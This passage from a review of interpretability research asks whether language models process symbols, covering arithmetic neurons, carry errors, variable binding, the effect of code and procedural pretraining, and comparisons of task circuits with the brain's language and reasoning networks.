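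The format of a problem may also matter little. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction.

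The researchers conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that a model fails when the circuit is in the wrong state. The correction rate is weaker support for this than it seems, because the copied activations came from layers where a probe could already read the answer. Copying them may simply have transferred the answer. This objection doesn't apply to the overlap between the neurons.

The shared neurons are the kind Nikankin and colleagues described, which suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts. A neuron that responds when a sum leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 looks like a narrow rule, but together with neurons for the other remainders, it could be part of a procedure that works for every sum. Nikankin and colleagues would object that repeating patterns are only part of the mechanism, since many neurons respond to ranges or other features. *Language Models Compare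 Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

There is also evidence that models represent carries, but it doesn't show that they use them. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes on a Llama-3-8B model could detect carries in three-digit sums almost perfectly by layer 19, but by that layer they could also detect the sum almost perfectly. Column addition has to compute the carry before the sum, whereas a model that found the sum another way would contain information about the carry as a by-product. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when models add several numbers, their internal states cluster by answer digit and, within each cluster, differ by the carry from the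 column to the right. This too describes what the activations contain. An earlier search found a carry variable in Llama, but it played no detectable role.

### Mistakes in long sums

Long sums pose another difficulty because people add from right to left, while language models write from left to right. Before writing the first digit of 147 + 291, a model has to determine whether the tens produce a carry. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models predict the carry from the next column alone. Here the tens add up to 13, so the answer starts with 4, not 3. This heuristic fails when the next column adds up to 9. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens produce a carry only because the units do, so a model that uses only the tens misses it.

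*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in 2025 on random sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. All became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most already made some errors at 20 digits.

Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In some, the model had shifted one number sideways, as if someone had misaligned the columns. In others, which Bie and colleagues call close carry errors, it had carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when one added up to 10. The two kinds account for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and a leftover group makes the numbers harder to align.

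Close carry errors behaved much like independent slips. If a model has the same chance p of going wrong at each close carry, it gets through n of them with this probability:

chance of no error = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of a slip at each close carry would get about 86% of sums with 15 close carries right. This formula closely predicted how many close carries several of the models would handle before their first error, although some did better than predicted at the last close carry.

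Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add and rely on error-prone strategies. But a person who knows the method and occasionally slips would make similar mistakes. So would a system that only estimates each column's total, since it could confuse 9 with 10 and carry wrongly. The errors therefore suggest that the models don't follow an exact procedure, but they don't show whether the models approximate the usual one. The results also don't cover models released since.

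In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report that models were nearly perfect at adding numbers up to the longest in their training but failed abruptly beyond that length. Six remedies from earlier research often moved the limit but did not remove it. Someone following a general rule should get gradually worse as numbers get longer, because there are more chances to make a mistake. The abrupt failure just past the training range suggests that the models' rule never covered longer numbers.

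Barman and colleagues connect this to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite set of past answers determines which of the two the person meant. The puzzle is a good reason not to infer a rule from test scores alone, but it was originally about people, so it cannot show that people have rules that models lack.

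### Stating a rule without following it

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, sees failures like these as symptoms of a "computational split-brain syndrome", in which models can explain procedures that they cannot reliably carry out. In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but both correctly explained how to compare decimals. Sonnet 4 even got the same comparison right when using it to illustrate the method.

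Zhang also cites earlier failures. In a test on facts about celebrities, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often failed to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother (the answer is five). These examples are from 2023 to 2025 and may not describe current models. Zhang's argument is meant to apply to every model of this general design, so it depends on the three reasons rather than on these examples.

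One is that a token's vector reflects all its uses, so "9.11" also carries associations with a date and with software versions. Another is that attention can only average what is already in the text, so feed-forward layers must produce any new number, and they can only approximate operations such as multiplication. The last is that explanations and calculations are both just text to predict during training, and nothing in training connects them. As evidence of this separation, Zhang found that LLaMA2-7B-chat's vectors for 250 arithmetic problems formed different clusters for explanations and calculations.

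The argument about training agrees with what happened in Haiku, but the clusters add little support for it. Explanations and calculations use different words, so their vectors would probably differ even if the same circuit produced both. The argument about feed-forward layers is the weakest, because a model has to choose among a limited number of tokens, and an approximate calculation can still give the right token the highest score. Bie and colleagues note that the architecture can in principle perform basic arithmetic exactly, and Smolensky and colleagues' compiled network followed its rules without error. Limits on what models learn therefore explain the failures better than limits on what they could compute.

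People also fail to apply rules that they can state. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) cites studies in which nearly all adults could define an even number, but often mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. People also agreed that every three-sided polygon is a triangle, then left out triangles with three unequal sides when choosing pictures of triangles. A gap between stating a rule and applying it shows that the rule does not fully control behaviour, in people or in models. It does not show that these adults lacked the concept of an even number. The attribution graph for Haiku is stronger evidence that the model does not follow the procedure it states, because it shows the model using a different method even when its answer is correct.

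### Believable conclusions

A rule of logic should give the same verdict whatever an argument is about. Consider two arguments:

- All birds lay eggs. Robins lay eggs. Therefore robins are birds.
- All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. Therefore crocodiles are birds.

Both arguments are invalid in the same way, but the first is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Psychologists have long known that people judge arguments valid more often when they believe the conclusion, an example of a content effect. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models of the time showed a similar bias.

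This is evidence against the models using a procedure that considers only the form of an argument. It is weaker evidence against symbolic processing in general, because a system could apply a rule and also let the plausibility of the conclusion influence its answer. Hong and colleagues used logic problems whose statements were arbitrary letters, so plausibility could not help, and the models still wrote correct proofs for most of the problems.

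People show content effects too, which is a good reply to anyone who says that models lack something people have. But it doesn't show that models process symbols. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude nearly the opposite from people's lapses, that everyday human reasoning is itself a form of pattern matching.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who has never heard the phrase "purple walrus" can understand it from its parts. Neural networks have often failed to handle new combinations like this. For example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it was an object. Such failures are more serious than occasional slips because a variable, by definition, can take new values. They also seem to conflict with the finding that language models build their vectors from roles and fillers.

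McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build such vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But the system learned the "queen" vector from text containing that word and does not compute it from the other three. If the training text had never contained "queen", its vector would be arbitrary and the sum would no longer work. The vectors for familiar words can therefore follow a systematic pattern that the system cannot extend to new words.

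The explanation fits the small transformer that Smolensky and colleagues trained on Swap puzzles, which almost always failed when the symbols were new. It would also explain why DISCOVER could predict combinations that were new to the formula, since the models' training data probably included them. But it can't be true of every network, because some of Li and Webb's networks were trained with each token in only one role and still solved puzzles that reversed the roles.

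McCoy and colleagues' idea is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to train networks on text from which they had removed particular combinations. If it is right, failures on new combinations are evidence against a fully general symbolic procedure, but not against one limited to the combinations a network has learned. Large language models train on such varied text that this limit may rarely be noticeable.

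### Is pattern matching the opposite of symbol processing?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching, which critics often say is all language models do, is a key ingredient of intelligence. To show how much it can do, they replaced most of the content words in a text with invented ones and asked models to translate the result into ordinary English. Given the surrounding passage, models translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

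The models had not simply memorised the texts, since one was a sports article that the researchers used on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the team names wrong, but correctly recovered a sentence about a player who had 88 receptions for 884 yards. The numbers were clues because they are typical of American football, and a procedure that ignored content could not have used them. These are selected examples, but they show that sensitivity to content, which causes errors in logic, can be useful in understanding language.

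Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people do mathematics and science by extending a pattern-matching mind with tools such as numerals, diagrams and language. On this view, exact procedures like long addition depend heavily on notation. If so, a model that has to answer at once is more fairly compared with a person doing the sum mentally than with one working on paper.

However, their argument could hold even if models have symbols. The patterns they mean range from fixed phrases such as "kick the bucket" to templates such as "subject, verb, object". A template that accepts any suitable noun as its object works much like a rule with a variable. A model that matches patterns may therefore be using concrete patterns or abstract ones. Llama seems to use a fairly abstract pattern in the neurons that add both numbers and months, and a more specific one in a neuron that responds only to answers between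 150 and 180.

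## Could training on human text teach these procedures?

The idea that people do mathematics by adding tools to a pattern-matching mind goes back at least to *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton in the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes. They asked how people can do logic if the brain works by settling on an interpretation of its input rather than by performing logical operations.

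Rumelhart and his co-authors give the example of 343 × 822. Hardly anyone can see the answer at a glance. But someone who has written one number above the other can see the first step, which is to put a 6 under the 3 and the 2. With the 6 written down, the next step is easy to see too. The person alternates between changing the page and recognising what to do next, so no step takes more than pattern matching. They called this "real symbol processing" and suspected that it is the main kind people can do.

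With practice, people can imagine writing on a page instead of doing it. For example, to work out what follows from "all A are B" and "no C are B", someone can draw or picture a circle for A inside a circle for B, with a circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C. On this account, the mental version comes from the physical one, and culture and schooling supply the notation. The researchers described these ideas as "highly speculative" and admitted that inventing a new notation might take a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out.

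Research on counting gives the proposal some support. Rothschild cites evidence that people seem to need a symbolic counting system to grasp the idea of exactly four or five things, but not of smaller numbers.

Lampinen's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* restates this proposal in light of language models. He argues that people are not born with classical symbol manipulation, and that what they internalise through effortful practice only approximates it. He points out that even professional mathematicians make many errors. The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that stayed open for almost 90 years, was notorious for flawed proofs before a language model found a counterexample. Lampinen argues that such errors would be surprising if human reasoning rested on a system that guarantees correct inferences. They are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a proof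 can have so many steps that even a very reliable rule-follower would make a mistake somewhere.

### What a page of working records

If the 1986 account is right, a written calculation contains much of the procedure. A worked multiplication in a training text records each step, and a model learning to predict the text has to work out each mark from the marks before it, as a person does when calculating on paper. Text also contains results without the steps, such as "343 × 822 = 281,946". To predict those, a model has to produce the answer without writing out the steps, so training also rewards it for doing some of the work internally.

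But text leaves out what happened in the writer's head. It shows that the next digit of a sum is 6, and many processes could produce that 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying a one but adds in another way, so it evidently learned the written procedure without using it for its own sums.

Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that networks learn from data generated by symbolic systems, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. They say that modern networks show humanlike behaviour of this kind only after such training. This makes human text a plausible source of the models' abilities, but it does not show how those abilities work. It also does not show that the writers' brains use symbolic processing, since a sentence consists of words in a grammatical order whatever process produced it.

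Griffiths and colleagues consider it an open question whether a network needs so much experience with symbolic systems. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, whereas people learn a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words. Networks trained on child-sized amounts of data do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Children encounter written symbols at school, but a few years of lessons are very different from training on a large share of the world's public code.

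### Does a learner have to start with symbols?

The gap in data is the best argument for the rival view that people are born with symbolic machinery. Any set of examples fits many rules, so a learner must favour some rules over others. Someone who learns that "1, 2 → 3" is valid might guess "3, 4 → 5", because the numbers continue in order, or "3, 4 → 3", because it reuses a symbol from the example. Defenders of innate machinery argue that people learn quickly because they start with the right preferences, built from elements of logic, geometry or physics. Rothschild lists Gary Marcus, and Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman, among those who argued that networks would need a classical symbolic system alongside them to reason as people do. Dehaene and colleagues' finding that adults with little schooling share a preference for regular shapes fits this view better than it fits the 1986 proposal.

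Griffiths and colleagues reply that a network can acquire such preferences through meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems. For example, each problem might contain a few pictures, labelled by whether they belong to a category, and some new ones to classify. If the category always depends on the same feature, such as shape or colour, the network learns to favour that feature in later problems. Predicting varied text may have a similar effect, because many texts contain a few examples of a pattern and then continue it.

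This shows that a learner can get its preferences from experience, as the network did from its long series of problems, but evolution could have given children theirs. A defender of innate machinery could also point out that engineers gave transformers attention, which resembles a computer's memory addressing. Perhaps training only succeeds because the architecture already contains part of a symbol system.

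### Variables from arbitrary tokens

Li and Webb tested both ideas by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles, varying the data and the architecture separately. Their main measure, the flip rate, comes from the experiment in which they swapped a network's average activity for A and B. They average over 1,000 prompts for each rule. On a new ABA prompt, they then change the activity at the third word of the example in every layer:

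new activity = old activity − average for A + average for B

For an ABB prompt, they do the reverse. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires, so other wrong answers do not raise it.

| What varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
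| Number of rules | Two: 5% | Ten: 95% |
| Tokens with a fixed role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new puzzles. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did solve new puzzles, but the supposed variable hardly affected their answers. They had learned some method that depends on the particular words. Such methods become harder to learn as the vocabulary grows, because 100 tokens form 9,900 ordered pairs but 10,000 tokens form almost 100 million, far more than the 2 million training puzzles could cover.

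Two rows of the table should be read with caution. The ten rules were five-item patterns such as ABCBA, while the two rules were three-item patterns, so the puzzles became longer as well as more varied. When every token has a fixed role, the averages for A and B come from different sets of words, so the swap changes more than the variable and a low flip rate is harder to interpret. The networks' failures on puzzles with reversed roles are clearer evidence of a shortcut, though only networks with a small vocabulary failed.

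Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained networks with 50 or 100 tokens for much longer, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, although accuracy had been high all along. The networks had replaced a statistical solution with one that used variables. This resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise, except that these networks could already generalise before their method changed.

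A much smaller network, with about half a million parameters instead of the usual 86 million, skipped the statistical phase. Both networks trained on 50 tokens. When the small network became accurate, its flip rate was 96%, while the larger network's was still 0%. The larger network became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. If so, a large language model's size might delay the development of variables, while the variety of its training data might speed it up. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger in models that large.

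### Networks without attention

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help with symbols. In one version, each position had its own feed-forward weights, so the network could not reuse what those weights learned at one position at another. A second version used the same vector as query, key and value, which removed a separation that symbol abstraction heads seem to use. Both versions had a flip rate of 100%. A third version compared queries and keys with a small learned network instead of multiplying them, and its flip rate averaged about 90%.

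The researchers then trained a plain feed-forward network without attention, which took in the whole puzzle at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. With a vocabulary of 10,000, it also solved puzzles that reversed the roles tokens had in training, the kind of generalisation Marcus doubted such networks could achieve.

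So a network can develop a variable without built-in machinery for one. That is a problem for the claim that symbols have to be innate, but not for the argument from the amount of data. The networks in the architecture experiments trained on 5 million puzzles, all designed so that only the relation between the words determines the answer, and a child gets nothing like this. The feed-forward network also handled only short puzzles of fixed length, and nobody knows how it represents the variable.

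A second task gave similar results. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", the word that follows Bob's first appearance. The researchers swapped the binding IDs of the two pairs and counted how often the network named the other property. This flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger ones. Again, the transformer and the feed-forward network both reached 100%.

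When no word served as both a name and a property, the flip rate fell to 44%. That condition is arguably the most realistic, since ordinary text rarely uses "Alice" as an adjective or "tall" as a name. Feng and Steinhardt found that large language models have binding IDs anyway, so something else in their training must make up for this separation. It may be the wide variety of names, properties and sentences.

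These experiments show that variables can develop without human text. They are much weaker evidence about what large language models learned from human text, because the sequences were artificial and the transformers developed only the first stage of Llama's three-stage circuit. Instead of using the later stages, they applied the rule by a rotation. Li and Webb suspect that the later stages require a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

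*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language models by training first on data from formal languages and simple algorithms, then on natural language, code or informal mathematics. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, starting with as little as 0.1–0.3% procedural data gave better results than standard training. This early training also left useful structure in the attention and feed-forward layers. Some of what helps a model learn from human text can therefore come from automatically generated data.

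### Which documents help a model reason?

To find out what models learn from real text, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers back to training documents in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how giving a document slightly more weight in training would change the probability of an answer. Retraining a model without a given document would be the ideal test of its effect, but repeating this for millions of documents would take too much computation.

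They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 80 questions for each model. Half were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half were simple mathematics problems, for which the models wrote out their steps. One type asked for the slope of a line through two points:

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others in the same way, even when the numbers differed. Each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. For the smaller model, the researchers found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents, but to only 7.4% of the mathematics problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

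The influential documents instead included explanations and demonstrations. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. The smaller model's top 100 included such documents for 16 of the questions.

This is the best evidence that models learn procedures from documents that contain them, but it has important gaps. The sample covered 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so it could have missed the most influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to reverse their conclusion, partly because many answers to individual arithmetic steps were in the sample but were not influential. They also left out the data from fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow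 instructions.

Two other limits matter more for the question of symbols. The method measured influence only on the feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed, but most of the evidence for variables comes from attention heads. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so the documents may have taught them which steps to write down. In the terms of the 1986 proposal, this would be learning to work on paper, and it would not show whether the models also internalised the procedure.

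### Does reading a rule teach a model to follow it?

The influential documents included both general descriptions of a method and worked examples. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They generated short Python functions that turn one whole number into another, gave them invented names, and trained models on the code of some functions without showing the output for any input. At test time, a model got only a function's name and an input, so it could not look up the code.

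Training on the code alone had little effect. The models did better if they were first trained on both the code and worked examples of other functions. After this preparation, Qwen3-14B gave the right output for 37% of inputs to functions for which it had been trained only on the code. Before training, no model got any right, as expected for invented functions.

One description could then replace up to 100 worked examples. It could also correct a bias in the examples. Ciphers in internet text often move each letter 13 places along the alphabet and rarely use other shifts. GPT-4o learned new ciphers more evenly from code that stated the general rule than from examples with a similar imbalance, and it did best with both.

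Human text contains many descriptions and worked examples side by side, so ordinary training may offer some of the same preparation. But Cook and colleagues arranged their material in stages, and their models still followed a rule less reliably than when it was in the prompt. The weak effect of code alone also fits Zhang's account of why models can state rules they do not apply.

### Training on code

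The models in that study learned functions better from code than from English descriptions. Code might also help with other tasks, since programs constantly assign values to variables and use the same function with different inputs.

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained small models on mixtures of natural language and code in different proportions. They kept the total amount of data constant in one set of experiments and the amount of natural language constant in another. They then fine-tuned the models to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas. The tests contained familiar words and phrases in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as a subject when it had appeared only as an object.

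More code generally meant better generalisation. On the harder examples in a simplified version of the task, the trend corresponds to a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. The models got better at putting the right word in the right role. Code had little effect on whether they closed their brackets, so they did not just get better at writing formulas. Code also helped with arithmetic, but when it replaced natural language, the benefit peaked at 40–50% code.

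Training on code made the models worse at another test of new combinations. The test was to turn active sentences into passive ones, which also requires keeping track of who did what. If code taught a general ability to fill roles, it should have helped here too. The benefit seems to depend on the output looking like code, at least in models of this size (374 million parameters).

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared existing models with versions trained further on large amounts of code. The versions trained on code were better at tracking how the state of things changes over a text in ordinary English. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, which makes it less likely that the extra training alone explains the improvement and suggests that exposure to symbols in general is not enough.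 Code may help more because its variables change value from line to line, as the contents of a box do in a story, but the study did not test this explanation.

### Copying a procedure or finding one

A model that has learned from worked calculations might have copied the human procedure, so that its internal states correspond to the written steps and follow the same order, or it might have found another procedure that predicts the same text. The same documents would be influential in either case, and the answers could be the same.

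Copying is clearest in a model's written output. When a model sets out a long multiplication in columns, it reproduces a layout and a sequence of steps that people invented. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) offers some evidence that models can copy more than the written form. It reports that coding models separately represent what a program computes, its programming language, and its strategy. A model that represents the strategy has learned more than which outputs go with which inputs. Fine-tuning on invented algorithms in Python also carried over to other programming languages, so the models had not just learned the Python text.

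The circuit for ABA puzzles is a better candidate for a procedure that the model found itself. People hardly ever write down how they notice that two words are the same, so there is no written sequence of steps for Llama to copy. The same is true of binding IDs. But text contains many passages that are easier to predict for a system that can detect repetition or remember who has what.

Li and Webb's results show that training data can constrain a model's procedure only loosely. On the same kind of puzzle, the model learned a statistical method early in training and a method with variables later, and even the later method differs from Llama's. Human text is far more varied, which rules out more shortcuts, but a model trained on it could still learn a different method from the one its writers used.

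Researchers could test whether a model copies a procedure from human text or finds it independently. They could train two models on text that differs only in whether it includes worked examples of the procedure, then compare the models' circuits as well as their answers. If the intermediate steps appeared only inside the model trained on the examples, copying would be the better explanation. The studies of slopes and of code mixtures measured influence and accuracy, so they don't show whether the models learned to carry out the steps internally or only to write them.

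## Do language models process symbols only when a task calls for it?

The brain stays active without a task, so researchers can compare its activity at rest and during a task. They can't make this comparison with a language model, because it computes nothing between prompts and, when it receives text, runs all its layers on every token, whether the text is a logic puzzle or a recipe.

The claim that language models process symbols only when engaged in a task is worth testing only if some texts count as tasks and others do not. Developers train a model to predict the next token of everything it reads, so if predicting the next token counted as a task, the model would always be engaged in one and the claim would be trivially true.

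### What "on task" could mean for a model

On one reading, a model is on task when the prompt poses a problem. The words "dog cup dog, pen hat" could appear in a puzzle or in a transcript of a toddler naming things. To test whether the setting matters, researchers would have to give a model the same words in both settings and look for the variable A in each. McCoy and colleagues found that task-specific roles fitted GPT-OSS best when the prompt posed a problem. This suggests that the setting may matter, but they did not run that comparison.

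"On task" can also describe a circuit instead of a prompt, meaning that the circuit affects the model's output. An attention head runs at every token and adds a vector to the residual stream, but the vector may be close to zero, or later layers may not use it. The direct test would be to disable the heads that solve ABA puzzles while the model processes newspaper articles or novels. If its predictions barely get worse, the heads matter only for special inputs. If they do get worse, the words where this happens would indicate what the heads normally do.

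The task might also begin only when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers can check whether the model writes more for harder problems and whether altering a written step changes its answer.

These readings can give different answers for the same case. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for "6 plus 9" also helps it predict the year in a journal citation. Nobody has asked for a sum, but part of an addition circuit contributes to the output. The feature seems to activate because the next token depends on one. One citation is weak evidence, but it casts doubt on the reading based on prompts, at least for arithmetic.

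### One expression, two instructions

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, came close to making the comparison needed to test that interpretation. They gave models the same arithmetic expression with different instructions. One task was to complete "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" with "5". Another was to complete "The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is" with "two times one plus three", which requires no calculation. A further task presented the sums in words.

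The researchers looked for each task's circuit in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They made 500 pairs of prompts whose correct answers differed. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from the other prompt in the pair. The top 2.5% of connections by this estimate formed the circuit.

The circuits for calculating from digits and from words were relatively similar, while those for calculating and for spelling out the same expressions were less so. This is good evidence that at least the part of a model's computation that leads to the answer depends on what the prompt asks for.

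The separation was incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling circuit could also do the sums reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a circuit of fixed size includes connections that spelling does not need. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks when the researchers kept only the smallest circuits that preserved 85% of performance.

A more basic limit is that the method ranks connections by their effect on the output, and the main experiments considered only the first token of the answer, which is "two" for the spelling task. If the model still worked out that the expression equals 5, that result would not affect whether it writes "two", so the connections that computed it would rank low and be left out of the circuit. The experiment can show that the calculation does not influence the spelled-out answer, but not that the calculation does not happen. Subtracting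 one brain scan from another has a similar weakness. A better test would be to train a probe to detect the result when the prompt asks for it, then use the probe to look for the result while the model is spelling.

In another task, the models had to name the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, which is "2 * 5". Qwen3-8B always got this right, but it used a different circuit for this task than for sums, and neither circuit could fully do the other's task. Someone following the rules taught in school has to decide the order of operations before calculating. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models have no separate step for this and may compute several terms at once, or rely on a collection of heuristics.

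### Do grammar and reasoning use different circuits?

If models separated language from reasoning as the brain does, they might not use their reasoning circuits to process ordinary sentences. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story).

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters use separate mechanisms for formal and functional linguistic tasks. The formal tasks included completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", choosing between "he" and "she", and giving the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks included saying what a particular box contains, naming the colour of an object, and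 giving the capital of a country. For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

They then compared the circuits in two ways. One was to count the connections they share:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The median overlap for all pairs of tasks was 0.11. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared 20 connections (20/180).

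The other way was to test whether one task's circuit can do another task. The researchers ran the model on the second task but kept only the first task's circuit intact. Everything else received its values from a prompt with a different answer. They called the result cross-task faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit intact − score with nothing intact) / (score of the full model − score with nothing intact)

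A value of 1 means the borrowed circuit does the task as well as the full model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

Circuit overlap showed almost no division between formal and functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Models therefore have nothing quite like the brain's language network, which handles word meanings and grammar in the same areas. Cross-task faithfulness did suggest a division, with medians of 0.11 and 0.14 within the groups and 0.01 and 0.05 between them. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, all the formal tasks clustered together. The pattern was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

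Hanna and colleagues trust faithfulness more because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. This is reasonable, since two circuits can share a few crucial connections and differ in hundreds of minor ones. But even the higher medians are low, so most circuits could do very little of another task from their own group.

A "backbone" of feed-forward layers made up much of the overlap between the circuits. Every circuit used all of these layers, from the beginning of the network to the end. A model does not have one block of layers for sentences and another that it uses only for problems.

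Even a clean division between the groups would not show that models use symbols only for reasoning. To choose "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", a model has to link the verb to its subject and ignore the nearer noun, which is a case of binding. To turn "trult" into "trults", it has to apply a pattern to a new word, which is what Marcus thought variables were for. Both count as formal tasks. The comparison between the groups is therefore about where models do different kinds of work, and some of the best candidates for symbol processing are in ordinary grammar.

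### Searching for the brain's networks

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a language network in models as neuroscientists do in brains with imaging. They compared each model's activity on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two. When they set these units to zero, all ten models they tested lost much of their ability to use language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Setting random units to zero had no such effect.

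They then looked for a counterpart of the multiple demand network in the models. Such a counterpart should respond more to hard arithmetic than easy arithmetic, and disabling it should reduce performance most on the hardest mathematics problems. Only three of ten models showed this pattern.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with more discouraging results. Disabling the units that responded most to hard arithmetic did not reduce mathematical performance more than disabling random units. On one standard test, disabling the least responsive units reduced performance the most.

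These results are better evidence about the method than about the models. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few units in a language model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Such units easily show large differences between two sets of prompts, and setting them to zero can damage a model whatever their function. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a related problem in 17 models. Ranking neurons by how active they are in a given language gave different results from ranking them by how much they affect the model's predictions. The objection also applies to *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), which reports a network that responds more to multi-step arithmetic than to stories. This finding concerns the network's activity rather than its effect on predictions, and the response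 was much less selective than the one for language.

The strongest evidence for a brain-like division comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which they sorted into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning consisted of arithmetic, logic and code. Instead of picking active neurons, they estimated each neuron's effect on the answer:

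importance = (activity on one prompt − activity on its partner) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

They kept the top 0.1% for each task, counted how many neurons the tasks shared, and disabled each set in turn.

| Comparison | Same group of tasks | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues: overlap of connections (median) | 0.15 formal, 0.11 functional | 0.11 |
| Hanna and colleagues: cross-task faithfulness (median) | 0.11 formal, 0.14 functional | 0.01 and 0.05 |
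| Han and colleagues: overlap of neurons (mean) | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Han and colleagues: loss of accuracy after disabling neurons (mean) | 25.9% | 2.5% |

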